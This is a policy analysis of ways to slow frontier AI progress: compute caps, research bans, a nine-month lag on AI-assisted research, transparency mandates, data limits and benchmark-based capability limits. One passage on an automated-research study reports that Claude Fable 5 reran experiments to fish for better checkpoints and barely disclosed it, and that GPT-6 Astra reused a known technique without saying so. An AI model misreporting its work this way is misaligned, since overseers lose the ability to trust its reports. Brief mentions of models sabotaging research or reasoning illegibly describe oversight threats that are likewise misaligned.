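A company that loses compute could hire more people, or have the people it has design their experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. The one attempt to measure it that Cunningham and colleagues could cite is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

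One estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. Companies should respond by buying many more chips per employee if chips and researchers are easy to swap, but should hardly change the ratio if the two only work in combination. The companies bought so many more chips per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

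Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this because a researcher in 2024 may need to test ideas on models close in size to the latest ones, which had grown enormously since 2014. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than salaries, and the new estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

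Suppose a rule cuts research compute to a tenth, and compute and researchers start with equal weight. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, research continues at 46% of its old speed, and the company can restore the old speed with two and a half times as many researchers. With an elasticity of zero, research slows to 10% of its old speed, and hiring more researchers doesn't help.

We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The method uses only changes, so a different ratio would give the same result as long as it stayed constant. But the ratio may well have changed, and they say this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.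 The first estimate rests on better data, but if that version of the calculation were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

Nobody seems to have produced a better measurement since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, says experiment compute could be a bottleneck, cites Whitfill and Wu, and leaves the question to future research. Others assume a number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because salaries make up about 70% of research spending across the economy. That leaves 0.3 for everything else. If the remainder were all compute, a tenfold cut in compute would halve the speed of research. Gan assumes that speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so the same cut would reduce it to 32% of its original level. These guesses fall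 between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

The second estimate also implies that Calero's cap on single training runs could help companies find new methods faster. If progress depends on the number of experiments close to the frontier in size, then limiting the size of the frontier means each of these experiments needs less compute, and a company with the same research budget could run more of them. The cap on final runs would therefore need the cap on research compute as much as the research cap needs it.

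### How long a limit lasts when compute keeps growing

Suppose Gan is right that the speed of research scales with the square root of research compute, and a rule cuts the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research from 50% to 5%. Research compute falls tenfold, so research slows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

But the company keeps buying chips. If its total compute quadruples every year, 5% of the total will equal the original research compute once the total has grown tenfold. That takes log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, so after about 20 months research is as fast as it was before the rule began. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year, and at that rate the recovery would take 25 months. The square root affects how much research slows at first, but not how long it takes to recover, since any formula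 for research speed gives the same speed for the same amount of compute.

Better models shorten the time that research under a compute limit takes to return to its starting speed. In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months without a rule to go from doing all of a software engineer's work to beating top experts at almost everything. By the end, the models do research ten times as fast with the same compute. On that assumption, research under the limit returns to its starting speed in 15 to 16 months.

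The company is still behind where it would have been, because without the rule its research would have sped up too. Gan calculates that halving the research share would delay the end of the scenario by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 if compute weren't growing. The table uses the same formula for two stronger rules. One cuts the research share to 5%, and the other caps research compute at its first-day level.

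| Capability that would arrive without a rule in | Research share cut to 5% | Research compute frozen at its starting amount |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 14 | Month 7 |
| Month 12 | Month 25 | Month 17 |
| Month 18 | Month 33 | Month 32 |

Both rules delay the final capability by more than a year, but at very different times. The cut to 5% delays progress by about eight and a half months at the start. The delay then grows more and more slowly, and would never exceed 20 months however long the scenario lasted. The AI Futures Project found the same weakness in its own floors. The freeze has almost no effect in the first six months. After that it gets stricter relative to what the company could do, and the last stretch takes over 14 months instead of six.

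If time late in the process is worth the most, a limit on the amount of compute is better than a limit on the share. It also takes no compute away from companies when it starts, which might make it easier to pass. But by month 32 the company would have about 39 times as much compute as it started with and could use only 1.3% of it for capabilities research. This creates an overhang, because the company could speed up enormously if the rule ended. A share-based rule could have a similar effect if the permitted share fell fourfold each year.

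The months in the table depend on a square-root relationship that nobody has measured and on compute growth that might not last. The comparison between the two rules is probably more reliable than any single date, because it follows mainly from the fact that a fixed share of a growing total also grows.

### What automated research changes

AI agents can increasingly do the work of researchers, but they run on chips, so a rule that counts the compute they use limits both experiments and artificial researchers. A company under that rule can make up for lost experiments only with human staff and better methods, and it can't hire a million people. If the rule didn't count internal inference as research, the company could run a million artificial researchers instead, and these would make up for the lost experiments if compute and researchers are good substitutes. That makes the definition of research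 one of the most important in the law.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested how much an automated researcher can do with limited compute. They asked two models to come up with a new post-training method and compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, enough to run eight chips for about 16 days.

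GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, though its method made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding what Sol gained by rerunning near-identical experiments until one came out well. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It also repeated its runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and barely mentioned this in its write-up.

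Newer models still didn't match SDPO, though they had probably read about it in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the technique from memory without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. So even models that had the right idea had trouble carrying it out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that, in a separate test of open-ended research, agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never really changed their approach afterwards.

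Agents do better on narrower tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model by itself from a fairly vague prompt. Applying a known procedure to a new model is still useful work, and when agents do it, people have more time to think about what to try next.

For now, artificial researchers seem to be limited more by their judgement about what to try than by compute. That could change quickly, and a cap would then have much less effect. At $2 an hour, the $2.5 billion that OpenAI would have left under a 5% limit would pay for about 400,000 attempts the size of Owen and Bye's. If one attempt in a thousand found something as good as SDPO, agents would produce 400 new methods a year. But somebody would have to pick those out from 400,000 reports, many of them exaggerated, and then test the best ones on large models.

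A cap on research compute would have the most effect on that last step, running experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as its staff used coding agents more and got more compute. According to the same article, compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. If agents make ideas and code very easy to produce, most of the remaining work is running experiments, which requires chips.

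### What counts as research

How much a 5% limit restricts a company depends on what counts toward it. Synthetic data is the biggest uncertain case. Running Heron to produce training data is inference, but it is done to build a better model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that a leading company would eventually spend 20% of its compute on generating training data, 35% on experiments and 5% to 10% on running AI researchers. If synthetic data didn't count, a company under a 5% limit could use four times that amount to generate training data for its next model and still comply.

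Calero counts compute as research if the company controls it and the output helps research in some way. That covers synthetic data, failed runs, internal coding agents and access to another company's model, but not a model that does the company's accounts. The principle is sensible but hard to apply in borderline cases. An agent that fixes bugs in the customer service software one day may work on the training code the next, and a company facing a tax on research has an incentive to classify the agent as customer service. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the compute that served customers from all the compute the company owns and seeing whether the remainder matches its declared research.

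The AI Futures Project proposes limiting capabilities research by setting floors on other uses of compute. A company would have to show that at least 70% of its compute went to customers and at least 25% to published safety work. Anything it couldn't place in either category would count toward the remaining 5%, so the regulator would never have to define capabilities research, and doubtful cases would count against the company. But ordinary uses such as accounting would compete with research for the same 5%. Companies would also try to stretch the definition of a customer, so the group wants to stop them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

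Safety research is harder to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The group proposes making companies publish this work, which would spare officials from having to classify it. But a company that doesn't want to reveal its best code won't use it in safety experiments, so the results may apply less well to its real models. The group would therefore allow some redactions and start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The floor would rise towards 25% only if the arrangement worked.

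Even its own assumption about spillover changes the result noticeably. If safety work helps capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would, the cut is effectively from 50% to 10%. By the square-root rule, research then slows by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.2, and recovers its starting speed after 14 months instead of 20.

Companies could also try to evade a cap by moving research to a separate firm with its own cap, so the law would have to count related firms' compute together. Unrelated firms are a bigger problem, because a cap on each company affects the leaders first, and they can still read what everyone else publishes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Calero concedes that limits on individual companies might therefore not be enough, and that governments might need to cap the whole field. Such a cap would have to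 cover universities and start-ups that have never trained a frontier model.

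## Could a rule restrict algorithmic research or training data directly?

A cap on compute weakens as methods improve, so a lasting cap seems to need some limit on the research that improves them. In their defence of MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they don't see how to avoid it. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate, and a regulator might get no warning of the next jump. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning that needs far less compute, which would make counting chips of little use.

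This argument is much stronger for a long halt than for a short delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap becomes nine times weaker in two years, and a regulator can allow for that by starting with a lower cap. If they improve 60-fold a year, the cap becomes 3,600 times weaker over the same period, and a cap low enough to allow for that would leave little room for useful training.

### The research that the MIRI draft would forbid

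The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability or greatly reduce the compute it needs.
- Ways to train a model across scattered sites, or to get around the treaty's compute limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide.

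An international body would sort algorithmic research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one, and could move the line between them. Countries couldn't fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

The draft covers methods for pre-training, post-training and inference, so a company couldn't get around it just by moving its researchers from one stage to another. But somebody has to decide which work "would materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and that is often unclear at the time. The paper that introduced the Transformer in 2017 was mainly about machine translation, so an official could easily have classed it as an application.

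Enforcement would focus on people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and takes reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. This may be feasible because the group is small. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. Barnett points out that the plan would fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if governments wouldn't open their classified programmes to inspectors.

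### What inspectors could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help verify such a ban, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations. How well they work depends largely on how many chips a secret research team needs. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study took fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need a much larger cluster, which is easier to find.

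Suppose a few researchers secretly invent a better training method on eight chips and want to use it to train a powerful model. If inspectors review the code for every training run in large, monitored data centres, they can look for methods that are new and relevant to frontier AI. The researchers would still have their discovery but couldn't use it at scale without a large data centre that inspectors don't know about.

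Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The best tools against them are probably whistleblowers and ordinary spying. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is a good model for rewarding whistleblowers. It offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In companies that inspectors already know about, an AI could screen research code and the tasks people give to AI models, and pass only suspicious cases to a human. That would protect trade secrets, but someone would have to check that the screening AI is competent and hard to fool. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability. A surprising score would justify an investigation but couldn't prove a violation, because nobody can predict well how capable a model will be from the compute and data used to train it.

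A ban on frontier research could delay dangerous capabilities by years even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that making it a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If the speed of research depends on the square root of effort, as Gan assumed for compute, research would slow to between 10% and 32% of its earlier speed. If methods now improve threefold a year, they would then take 20 to 63 years, instead of 6.3, to close a thousandfold gap between a compute cap and a dangerous capability. If they now improve 60-fold a year, they would take 5 to 17 years instead of 1.7.

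Both the guess and the square root could be badly wrong. The remaining effort might also be unusually productive if it were a state programme with some of the world's best researchers. Still, none of the compute limits is likely to cause a delay this long without repeated cuts.

### The nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule wouldn't restrict human researchers. If a model finished training in January, its developer could sell it immediately but couldn't use it to help build its successor until October.

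The faster AI is improving, the more this rule slows it down. Suppose each successor to Heron takes 12 months of work at today's research speed, and the models companies use now are already old enough to be legal. In the fast case, each new model doubles research speed once researchers can use it, and in the slow case, each one adds 10%. The table shows the month in which each successor is ready.

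| Successor | Fast case, no rule | Fast case, nine-month lag | Slow case, no rule | Slow case, nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 23.7 |
| Third | 21 | 28.5 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 33 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

The fourth successor arrives ten and a half months late in the fast case but only two and a half months late in the slow one. In the slow case, AI contributes little to research, so help from a nine-month-old model is almost as good as help from a new one. In the fast case, each model is a big improvement, so the rule holds back the help that would have made progress explode. Someone who doubts that an explosion is coming can therefore support the rule, because they would expect it to cause little delay.

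In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the lag allows faster progress at low levels of capability than floors on compute for customers and safety do, and slower progress at high levels, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable. The lag would also delay the point at which a badly behaved model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that companies often do the reverse now, using new models in their own research before releasing them. The 14 days that Anthropic has promised to wait are about a twentieth of the proposed lag.

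Companies could partly get around the lag with compute. They could run more copies of an old model, let it work longer on each task or build a better harness for it. A company with enough chips could recover some of what the newer model would have contributed. The lag would therefore work better alongside a cap on research compute.

An auditor would also have to decide what counts as assistance, and the borderline cases would be much the same as under a cap on research compute. Synthetic data is probably the most important, because much of the loop would continue if Heron could write its successor's training data from the first day. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

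Some American politicians want to go further and ban certain kinds of AI. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Companies already rely heavily on models to write research code, so a broad definition of self-improvement would outlaw their everyday work, while a narrow one might not apply until AI did nearly all the work. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence itself, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That would ban an outcome, and researchers might not know which experiment would lead to it.

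Unlike the MIRI draft, the lag restricts a tool instead of a research topic. People could study and publish whatever they liked, and no official would have to judge which ideas are dangerous. But methods that humans discover would keep weakening any compute cap, so the lag can't replace a ban on research in a halt meant to last for decades.

### Making companies publish their research

A law could also weaken the incentive to do capabilities research by making companies share the results. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the US and China, recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all code, experiments and documentation from frontier projects would become public almost immediately. Model weights and some training data would stay secret.

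At present, a company that finds a better algorithm gets an advantage over its rivals. Under this plan, the company would pay for the research, but its rivals would get the algorithm too. The supplement gives the example of "neuralese", a way for models to reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was trying it, and would gain little by going first.

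The incentive wouldn't disappear, because a company with twice as many chips as its rivals could still make more use of a shared algorithm. Publication would also help followers catch up and give secret projects the methods that the MIRI draft is meant to keep from spreading. So the plan also relies on the two governments to limit progress directly, with publication as a second safeguard.

Keeping methods secret is hard. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside guarded sites and only redacted reports came out, 47% would still leak, mostly because people remember what they have learned. Locking the researchers in would reduce this to 14%. If these guesses are about right, total transparency would leak only about 20 percentage points more than guarded sites.

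Politics is probably a bigger obstacle. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models and companies' risks, says the policy would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. It predicts a more limited system of outside auditors. The AI Futures Project makes a similar concession in its proposal for the US alone, which would require companies to publish only safety research. Having to publish could also discourage some useful safety work, since a company might avoid experiments that would make its models look bad.

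### Limits on training data

Data is the remaining input that a rule could limit directly. The AI Futures Project proposes bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on customers' data. These bans mainly protect the minimum it proposes for compute for customers.

Both bans restrict where a company gets its data rather than how much it has, which makes them easier to enforce. Purchases leave contracts and payment records, and auditors with full access could see whether customer logs go into a training run. But a company could still generate data with its remaining research compute or pay people to write it. The bans would close a loophole in a compute rule, but on their own they would do little to slow progress.

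A limit on the total amount of data would be much harder to enforce. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The data can be reused, and anyone with a copy can make another, so a regulator can't get a dataset back once several people have it.

It isn't clear what the regulator would count, either. DeepSeek's 800,000 reasoning examples were tiny next to an ordinary training set, but they greatly improved a smaller model. A practice environment for reinforcement learning is a program that can produce new problems indefinitely, so it has no fixed size.

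Scher suggests limiting the share of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it or the subjects it may cover. One example would cap code at 5% of training data to make models worse at AI research. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens could still include 750 billion tokens of code. A company that wanted two trillion could add other text until the total reached 40 trillion, although under a compute cap the added text would use much of its allowance. Coding is also one of the main things customers want from these models. Inspectors would need a reliable way to confirm which data went into a model, and only early methods exist.

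### Safety research and lost benefits

The overlap between safety and capabilities research is a problem for bans too. The MIRI draft restricts research based on its effects, not the researchers' intentions. It could therefore forbid a method that makes Heron's reasoning easier to check if the method also helped Heron find its own mistakes. The AI Futures Project suggests an alternative to publication that doesn't need a sharp line between the two kinds of research. Auditors would estimate how much a company's safety research could improve its frontier models, and the government would adjust the required amount of safety compute accordingly. This is better than treating the two kinds of research as separate, but the estimates would be subjective.

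A ban would also stop work that is objectionable only because it makes AI better. Methods that save compute make AI cheaper for everyone, and IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible benefits of more advanced systems. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. That would preserve some of the benefits, but a drug discovery tool may improve mostly because the general model it is built on improves.

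Scher warns that governments could use systems for tracking researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it might let one to ten people control superintelligence. This reply depends on how likely superintelligence is without a ban, so someone who expects AI progress to slow by itself has little reason to accept the surveillance.

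### Free speech

In the US, a ban on publishing AI research would probably face a serious constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

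The government failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear ideas as secret from the moment someone has them. The Atomic Energy Act allows this, and the MIRI draft cites that law as a precedent.

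Mark and Scher think courts would want hard evidence of the danger from AI, which they didn't believe existed in 2025. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gives the government more evidence, but a judge would probably still see a stolen test answer as far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb. Academic work would have the strongest constitutional protection, and commercial research might have less. A treaty wouldn't avoid the problem, since the Constitution limits treaties too. MIRI's summary of the paper, now titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as a mentored project outside the team's expertise and a starting point for further work.

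A law is legally safer if it restricts experiments instead of publications. In an older law article, McDonald quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described the law on a right to do research as "ill-developed". Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld rules about software because of what the software does, even when the code was also a form of expression. They think a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to the courts. Even limits on computation might raise free-speech questions, though. The Scientific American opinion article *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* argues that a cap could restrict the production of text, images and music.

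Mandatory publication could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, according to LawAI, and the case is now on appeal. Total research transparency would require far more disclosure than AB 2013 does. Lawfare explains that such cases depend partly on whether the judge treats the disclosure as commercial speech, and that a 2018 Supreme Court decision made disclosure laws harder to defend.

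The lag rule looks easier to defend than a secrecy law or a publication law, because it restricts companies' use of software without restricting what people may say. Scher similarly argues that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### When AI systems do the research

A ban that works by tracking a few thousand experts assumes that progress needs them. That is reasonable for now, since AI agents still struggled with open-ended research in the autumn of 2026. But Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if AI can replace them. A government might notice if 200 leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme, but it would have more trouble noticing 200,000 copies of a model in a hidden data centre. A small model might even run on hardware that anyone can buy.

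Inspectors could respond by checking what models do. Scher suggests software that scans prompts and outputs on monitored chips for forbidden research, or chips that run only approved models. But users could disguise their requests, and neither measure would work in a data centre that inspectors haven't found. Similarly, the lag rule would hold back a company with on-site auditors but not a secret project, which could use a model capable of research the day it became available for anyone to download.

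## Could the rule limit measured capability instead of inputs?

Caps on compute, bans on research and limits on data all restrict an input to an AI system, so companies can try to make up for it with another. A rule could instead limit how capable the system may be, as measured by tests. If the makers of Heron's successor improved it with better data instead of a longer training run, its scores would still rise, and the gain would count towards the limit. Nobody would have to guess how fast algorithms improve, or lower the limit each year to allow for their progress.

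The hard part of limiting capability is measuring it. A regulator can count chips, but it has to test a model to find out what the model can do, and the law would have to turn the test results into a number that courts can enforce.

### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the results of many tests on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index built from mathematics tests. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b, and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

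chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on one scale, because other models took both tests.

Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. But for a model already four units above the difficulty, one more unit only raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%. Old tests therefore stop distinguishing between good models, and the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

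METR uses a measure that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a two-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it doesn't necessarily work for two hours itself.

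### Limiting the yearly rise

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a law had limited the rise to seven points a year from 1 January 2026, when the best score was 155.07. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with a score of 162.48. The limit wouldn't have reached that score until late January 2027, so the law would have delayed Fable 5 by about seven and a half months.

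A law based on time horizons could limit the number of doublings. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or one doubling roughly every three and a half months. If the law allowed one doubling a year, a year of progress at the recent rate would take more than three years.

In 2023, a commenter suggested an early rule of this kind to Nardo, based on a basket of benchmarks. Nardo wanted to change the basket's contents as people used AI for new things. The commenter soon noticed that companies would have a reason to move into fields the basket didn't cover. The proposed fix was to give each new field a low starting score and let that score rise at the same rate as the others.

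Limiting the percentage increase in a raw test score works poorly. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the score, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by only 10%, even though the model makes 90% fewer mistakes. An index like Epoch AI's handles this better.

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a research note for Forethought, proposes speed limits for individual companies. Each company would work out how fast it could advance while staying safe with its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. The note also suggests setting the danger level at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress here means better methods, including better prompts and harnesses, not gains from buying more chips.

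The warning sign comes earlier, when progress reaches twice its old pace. If a company used to halve the compute it needed every year, the sign would be an eightfold reduction within 18 months that AI plausibly caused. The company would measure its progress every two months and pause if it saw the sign, unless it already had strong protections, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing its models. Davidson worried that progress might jump from less than twice the old pace to more than three times before anyone noticed, so companies would also test whether AI could do research tasks by itself.

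These limits were voluntary and had exceptions. A company could go faster if it would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious competitor, and it could write a new policy with a higher limit. A law would remove both exceptions, at least within one country. But someone would have to choose a number that applied to every company, whereas Davidson let each company judge what its own procedures could handle.

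### One model, several scores

A model's score also depends on the harness and the amount of compute it uses, so a rule has to specify both. For example, GPT-6 Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came largely from a better harness.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models that both scored 53 on its index of intelligence. Gemini 4 Argon, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 62,000 tokens and $1.99 per task. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum setting, averaged 27,000 tokens and $3.26. If the rule tested every model with 27,000 tokens per task, Argon might score lower and stay under a limit that Astra exceeded. A budget of $2 per task would restrict Astra instead. A dollar budget would also buy more inference each year as prices fell.

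The seven-point law would have run into this problem in its first year. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 scores 158.67 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, scores 161.71. GPT-5.5 would have become legal in early July 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in mid-December. OpenAI could have lawfully developed GPT-5.5 in July, then broken the law in August by having it use more computation per answer.

A regulator would probably be safest testing each model with the best harness available and as much compute as its developer would ever use. That would be expensive, and companies can afford far more inference on their own research than any customer can. A researcher may also find a better harness months after the test, so the regulator would have to retest old models and decide whether a company is liable when a model it trained legally is later found to exceed the limit.

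### The model exists before its score

Before a training run, a company can only guess how good the model will be. If it guesses too low, it ends up with an illegal model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview arrived with more than eight months' worth of progress only two months after the previous models. Under a law that halved the rate of progress, eight months' worth would have taken 16 months, so Anthropic would have had to wait another 14 months to use the model.

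In that time, someone might steal the model, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to use it quietly for research. The government could order Anthropic to delete the model, but Anthropic would still have the methods and data that produced it.

Companies could reduce the risk by testing the model partway through training and stopping early. They also forecast how well their models will perform, and Anthropic showed METR its forecasts for a future model this autumn. A law could require such a forecast before each large run, with a safety margin and a penalty for exceeding it. The margin would need to be large, since Mythos Preview was more than six months ahead of schedule.

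A proposal from the AI Futures Project avoids the problem by restricting what companies may use a model for. As an alternative to the nine-month lag, it suggests allowing only models below a certain score on an index to help with AI research. A company could then keep and sell a model that turned out better than expected. The group thinks a fixed limit would be practical in a single country only if it were fairly high.

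### What the scores leave out

Developers usually want high scores, but under a cap they would want low scores on the tests that count and as much ability as possible everywhere else. They would then substitute between skills instead of inputs, which would be easy wherever the index has few tests.

Current measures have large gaps. In its April report, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived: its own index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. All three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a speed-up there because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from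 before reasoning models.

METR has started to fill some of the gaps. For its November update, it asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But human experts have to grade this kind of work, which is slow, and a company can dispute an expert's opinion more easily than a failed computer check.

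A high score may also greatly overstate how much useful work a model can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with data on real research tasks inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A regulator could therefore be strict about test-score gains that make little difference to research, and miss a smaller gain in judgement that makes a large difference.

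The other gap is at the top of the scale. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR could no longer put a good upper limit on the model's ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It was unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. By May, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That range covers 3.6 doublings, so if a law allowed one doubling a year, the uncertainty in a single score would span more than three years of permitted progress.

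The 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. That range still spans 1.7 doublings, but a regulator who had to choose would do better with the 80% horizon. METR also reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and their title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". New tasks keep a measure useful, but they can change earlier estimates. METR's estimate of the doubling time roughly halved after an earlier revision of the tasks and the addition of newer models. Epoch AI's scores also change when it updates its data. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in an earlier Epoch AI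 analysis and has 153.06 now. Under the seven-point law, that difference equals almost seven weeks.

### How much better is one point?

A limit on speed needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. A one-point gain on a benchmark can mean a small improvement or a huge one, unlike a one-degree rise in Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature.

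Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law that allowed the horizon to double once a year would have permitted little real progress while models were in the easy range and much more afterwards, when it would matter most.

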